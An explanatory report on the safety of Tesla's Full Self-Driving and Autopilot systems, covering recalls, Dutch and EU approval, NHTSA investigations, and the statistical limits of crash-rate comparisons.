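On 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of the beta. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings, and some cars braked by themselves. Tesla put cars back on the previous version and issued a corrected one within about two days. It traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. Tesla then recalled 11,704 cars, which in practice meant registering the software fix with the federal regulator, NHTSA.

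An attentive driver can do little about unnecessary braking, because the car has already slowed by the time the driver realises there is no reason for it. Whether a crash follows then depends on the driver behind. Supervision works best against errors that develop slowly enough for the driver to anticipate them.

The February 2023 recall covered 362,758 cars and concerned how the beta drove. NHTSA found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, enter junctions on a yellow light without due caution, and respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall and fixed the cars with another update.

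In autumn 2021, about 15 months before the recall, owners complained on forums that their cars went straight on from a turn lane. A driver who read those posts could have known to watch for this error before the recall.

It has become harder to fix one error in FSD without risking another. In software with a separate rule for each situation, an engineer can change the rule for stop signs without changing the others. FSD now relies on a neural network that learned to drive from examples, and retraining it to handle stop signs can also change how it drives in other situations. Former employees told Reuters that each update improved some behaviour and made some worse.

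An update can also introduce functions that fail in new ways. Since September 2026, version 14.3.9 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving has been able to take control from someone who is driving manually, and to steer and accelerate as well as brake, if it predicts a crash that emergency braking may not prevent. This could save an inattentive driver, but drivers who have learned when to intervene now also have to be ready for the car to take control while they are driving. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) reports that Tesla has not published how often it expects the function to act or how it will handle false alarms.

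Releasing an update to a few customers first will expose common faults but not rare ones. Suppose that 1,000 cars in the first wave each drive 40 miles a day for two weeks, or 560,000 miles in total. An error that happens once in a million miles has a 57% chance of not occurring in that time. After a wide release to a million cars driving 20 miles a day, the same error would happen about 20 times a day.

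Individual customers are even less able to tell whether an update has helped. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14. He added that the difference was hard to notice on any single drive and showed only over millions of miles.

### Road users who did not agree to take part

An owner who switches on FSD accepts some risk in return for convenience or the pleasure of trying something new. A cyclist in the next lane is exposed to the risk too, without getting either benefit. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Consumer Reports that other road users do not know they are near a test vehicle and have not consented to the risk.

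Pedestrians do not consent to learner drivers either, so lack of consent alone cannot determine whether releasing unfinished driving software is acceptable. Society accepts learners because new drivers need practice, and it limits the risk by requiring supervision. In many countries, a learner's car also carries a sign so that others can keep their distance. A Tesla using FSD, however, looks like any other Tesla, its supervisor need not be trained for the task, and a million cars can develop the same software fault overnight.

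If a driver supervising FSD is safer than the same driver alone, other road users benefit even if nobody asked for their consent. But they also bear some of the risk if FSD makes driving more dangerous, so it is hard to justify leaving the decision to Tesla and its customers.

Drivers in Europe, for example, could at first set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A car braking hard needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 31 metres from 75 km/h. Higher speed leaves less time to catch an error and makes a collision more likely if nobody catches it, so it raises two of the three quantities in the formula. In tests by a Brussels pedestrian association, the system exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches, according to Clubic.

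The Dutch vehicle authority has since approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). That lowers the 75 km/h to 55 km/h, from which the car needs about 17 metres to stop.

### Approval before or after release

In the United States, carmakers can release a driver-assistance system to customers without government approval. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Even Tesla's first beta legally counted as driver assistance because the driver remained responsible, so Tesla could release it to customers without the permits that some states require for testing automated cars.

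European authorities approve systems in advance. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stresses this difference and notes that European cars run different software from American ones, so results from one cannot simply be applied to the other. FSD does not meet all the requirements of UN Regulation No. 171, so RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

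One of the exemptions Tesla requested would let the car begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even when the monitoring system has just found the driver distracted. In support, Tesla reported that a monitoring warning had occurred in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. That share amounts to almost 13 million lane changes.

RDW approved the system for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Its own tests took more than 3,000 hours and included over 1,000 test runs, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and it now requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

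Testing on this scale can find common errors and poor design, but not the rarest failures. By the rule of three, an error that never appeared in 1.8 million kilometres could still occur once every 600,000 kilometres. In June, RDW announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. If "relevant" were clearly defined, this would rule out incident rates above about one per eight million kilometres. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* raises the question of which incidents were not considered relevant.

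Tesla's other European evidence is weaker. Seven road-safety researchers examined its studies for Reuters, and none found proof that FSD saves lives, according to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*. One study compared Tesla engineers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, and relied on indirect signs of danger such as how often people honked.

In Europe, an authority also tests each update and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie. This may delay fixes, but what drivers have learned about the car stays accurate for longer.

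Eleven more EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population, and adding Germany would bring the total to 47.1%, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Also adding France would raise it to 62.4%, still short of the 65% required.

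The deciding committee may vote on 15 December 2026. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes. Ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a rejection would also end the national approvals. The Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse six months after a rejection.

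China restricted testing by customers after its carmakers began competing to offer more ambitious systems. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop beta testing with customers, and to test updates properly and get approval before releasing them. Chinese drivers still supervise Level 2 systems and will find faults in them, but carmakers can no longer openly rely on customers to finish the testing.

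### What companies may call the software

NHTSA has no authority over advertising, so it could order a recall of the beta but not a change of name. California's motor vehicle department could act because it licenses carmakers and dealers. It brought a case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in 2022, and a judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department's December 2025 ruling gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and Tesla did so and avoided suspension. Since 2023, California law has also barred carmakers from describing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself.

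Germany had more influence over the name in Europe because Tesla needs its vote. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that the German transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading. It says the ministry announced on 6 October 2026 that it would support EU approval, after Tesla had offered to rename the system and agreed to the 10% speed margin. RDW has approved the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, for the car's display and the manual. The lower speed margin came in the same set of changes, so it will be difficult to tell whether the name alone makes drivers watch the road more.

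## What crash records and investigations show

Crash investigators work backwards from a crash, whereas researchers running experiments plan the failure in advance. In the United States, most crash investigation falls to NHTSA, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. A case usually starts as a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in NHTSA*.

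### Autopilot drivers who had time to react

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that the emergency crews or their vehicles were visible in the available onboard footage for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 222 metres in that time. In 11 crashes, the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the data indicated that their hands were on the wheel. Four of those cars had given no attention warning.

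The agency upgraded the case to EA22002 in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. By then, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they set aside 489 of these for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. The 489 include 75 crashes with FSD Beta, one of them fatal.

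Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle, person or object in the car's path. In another 145, the car lost grip, often on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver had cancelled Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road. All 13 fatal crashes were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The table gives the results from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

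| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators could establish what the driver did in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

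NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving and that Autopilot's warnings had not kept their attention on the road, even though they had met Tesla's monitoring criteria. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. Unlike the other systems NHTSA tested, Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted.

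The evidence is strong that many drivers had time to act and did not use it, but weaker on why. A log without braking looks the same whether the driver was reading a message or, like some of the drivers on Volvo's test track, looking at the obstacle and expecting the car to deal with it. The 54% of crashes in which drivers had five seconds or more does not measure how often Autopilot drivers fail to watch, because drivers who saw the hazard and braked mostly had no crash and are missing from the file. The analysis also gives no comparable percentages for manually driven cars, whose drivers sometimes hit things they could have seen.

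The crashes after an accidental override have a different cause. Cancelling Autosteer left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer steered. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Even a driver who knows every weakness of Autosteer can crash this way, because the mistake is about whether the system is on.

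### The recall of two million cars

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, effectively every car in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts. Tesla enlarged the attention warnings and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It tightened the checks just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways. Drivers would lose Autopilot for a week if the car had repeatedly forced them out of it. The fifth part was a new setting that lets drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental override also cancels the cruise control, and the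 car slows enough for the driver to notice.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a recall query into that question on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites new crashes, the agency's own tests, and Tesla's decision to make part of the remedy optional as the three reasons for the query.

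The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. On cars already sold, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

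Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the year or so to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. The reported rate is about three quarters lower, but this doesn't establish how many crashes the update prevented, because the 20 came from a preliminary count, cars received the update at different times, and crash reports can arrive months late. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures for those miles in May 2024 and does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

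### FSD when its cameras cannot see

Two further investigations concern FSD. NHTSA opened the older one in October 2024 over four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The investigation now includes nine crashes, one of them fatal.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. If the software misses the problem, the driver gets no warning, and what should have been an announced limit becomes a silent failure. The engineering analysis is to assess whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

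NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed so far, FSD often missed common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improvement on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has since said that another technique solves the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it. The agency also suspects that there were more than nine crashes, because Tesla described gaps in how it labels its crash data.

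Drivers can see fog and low sun, so in principle they have a cue to watch more closely, but they also need to know that these conditions blind the car's sensors. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that the nine drivers may not have realised this, or may not have realised that they were responsible for stepping in.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, with questions about whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another was Musk's reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A public warning like the original post might help a driver, but Musk contradicted it from a much better-known account. It is unknown whether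 any of the nine drivers saw either message.

NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without a sound, drivers can notice the alert only if they happen to look at the screen. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, and the investigation still appears to be open.

### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

The second FSD investigation, PE25012, concerns cars that break traffic law. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports described cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Others described cars that went straight from a turn-only lane, a problem that owners had complained about on forums in 2021 and that Tesla's February 2023 recall was supposed to fix.

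NHTSA's opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists media reports among what prompted the case. The 58 reports it counts are 44 complaints, 11 crash reports from Tesla and three articles, in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. Media coverage can therefore help start an investigation, but it may also affect how many complaints NHTSA receives. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, and nobody can tell how many of the additional ones came from drivers who had heard about the case.

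NHTSA is asking in particular whether some of FSD's manoeuvres are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped properly and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. A driver who has just watched the car stop has good reason to think it has detected the red light. If the car then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, it covers the first five metres in 2.2 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the movement, realise the light has not changed, and brake. Some reports also describe lane changes into oncoming traffic that gave the driver little warning.

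If investigators confirm these accounts, complacency is only part of the explanation, because even a driver who is watching may have too little time to react. Knowing about the fault beforehand would help more than watching alone. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Before that, a local driver who had read about the junction could have kept a foot over the brake.

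NHTSA asked Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time. On 12 January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026), which extended the deadline for two of the questions to 23 February. The case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation.

### The crash in Fairfield

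Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The crash seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on.

His statement is the main evidence that the system was in use. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed it and that the highway patrol has not named the car's model or software version. A driver in his position may have a reason to blame the car, or may be wrong about what was on when he fell asleep. The car's data logs could establish whether the system was on.

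If they confirm his account, the crash will raise the separate questions of why FSD did not stop for a closed road and why the cabin camera did not detect a sleeping driver in time. Until then, the crash cannot be counted as a failure of FSD or as evidence about complacency.

### Crash rates from insurers and from Tesla

Investigations cover only crashes that happened, so researchers have to compare crash rates to learn whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents.

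The American insurers' research group IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, have found no clear reduction in crashes from partial automation. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who heads vehicle research at IIHS, says of adaptive cruise control with lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." By contrast, systems that brake to prevent a frontal crash have halved front-to-rear collisions.

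Jermakian gave Motor1 no figures and did not describe the comparison group. Insurance studies of this kind usually compare cars that have a feature with similar cars that lack it, because a claim seldom records whether the feature was on. That makes a modest effect hard to find. Suppose that drivers use partial automation for a fifth of their miles and that it prevents a quarter of the crashes they would have had there. If crashes are spread evenly over the miles, claims fall by only 5%:

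0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

A small rise in crashes would be as easy to miss as a small fall. The insurers' findings are therefore evidence against a large safety benefit, but they are consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

Tesla reports a much lower rate of major collisions with FSD than with manual driving. Its evidence page for European regulators compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas, separating those with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, from those without. The table shows the reduction relative to each group.

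| Type of road | Compared with manual driving with active safety | Compared with manual driving without active safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main roads ("arterial") | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local roads | 40% lower | 71% lower |

The middle column is the fairer test of FSD, because the last one also includes the effect of emergency braking. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is more reliable than comparing them with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.

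Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates, and attributes them partly to the driver's ability to take over.

Tesla's data also leave out many crashes. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record. If Tesla misses the same share of crashes with and without the system, its ratios may still be about right. But its crash counts cannot fairly be compared with police figures, which include many smaller collisions.

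Tesla reports that over 90% of drivers in Europe made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before the car crossed a lane line. The company takes this as confirmation that FSD does not make drivers complacent during such manoeuvres. But those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about how customers behave.

Senator Markey's office, which disputes Tesla's safety statistics, has pointed out that they may influence how drivers use FSD. If drivers read that the system is several times safer than a human, they might reasonably watch it less, even though the figure depended on drivers watching it.

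### How the choice of road distorts a comparison

Even a system that has no effect on safety can appear to prevent crashes if drivers use it mostly on safer roads. For example, cars might crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles in cities, with or without the system. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles but only 40% of their manual miles on motorways, and the rest in cities, they will crash 0.65 times per million assisted miles and 1.4 times per million manual miles.

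| | Crashes on motorways | Crashes in cities | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Manual driving | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 | 1.40 |

Crash rates with and without assistance are identical when motorways and cities are analysed separately. Combining them makes assisted driving appear to have 54% fewer crashes, although the system has no effect.

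Tesla's evidence page separates its results by road type, which avoids this error, but a similar one can occur within a single type. Suppose city streets have one crash per million miles when they are quiet and three when they are busy. If drivers do 80% of their assisted city miles on quiet streets but only 50% of their manual ones, the rates are 1.4 crashes per million miles with the system and 2.0 without it. A system that has no effect on crashes would then seem to prevent 30% of them.

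That is not far from the 40% Tesla reports for local roads. The 69% it reports for main roads is harder to explain this way. With these invented rates, the gap would be only 67% even if every assisted mile were quiet and every manual mile busy. But drivers also decide when to use the system based on weather and time of day, and many take over just before a difficult junction. If they then crash, it may be counted as manual driving. Some of Tesla's reported benefit may well be real, but its data cannot show how much.

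### What the records leave out

The most important omission from crash records is the failures that drivers caught. NHTSA counted 211 frontal collisions involving Autopilot. If drivers caught 99% of the errors that could have led to one, there were about 21,000 such errors. If they caught 99.99%, there were about 2.1 million, and drivers missed errors one-hundredth as often. In the formula for the risk from a beta release, crash records supply only the result and none of the quantities used to calculate it.

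The records also lack the miles driven with each software version. If an older version had ten crashes in ten million miles and a newer one had five in two million, the newer one would have half as many crashes but two and a half times as many per mile. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version in each poor-visibility crash, but it asked for total miles only by month, driving mode and car model, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for each version.

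Crash records seldom show where the driver was looking, either. The older Autopilot data mostly cover hands, pedals and steering. Cars with a cabin camera could provide more. NHTSA has asked how the system classified the driver's attention during the 30 seconds before each traffic violation in a crash. If the classifications were correct, they would help distinguish drivers who looked away from those who watched and waited.

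Vehicle sensors don't record what drivers had experienced, seen or read before a crash. A log may show that a driver failed to brake for a lorry in low sun, but not whether the car had frightened them in the same conditions a month earlier, or whether they had watched a video of another Tesla failing in the same way. The Mountain View crash is an exception only because people close to the driver described his complaints. To find out whether knowing about earlier failures prevents crashes, investigators would have to routinely ask drivers about it, including those who braked in time.
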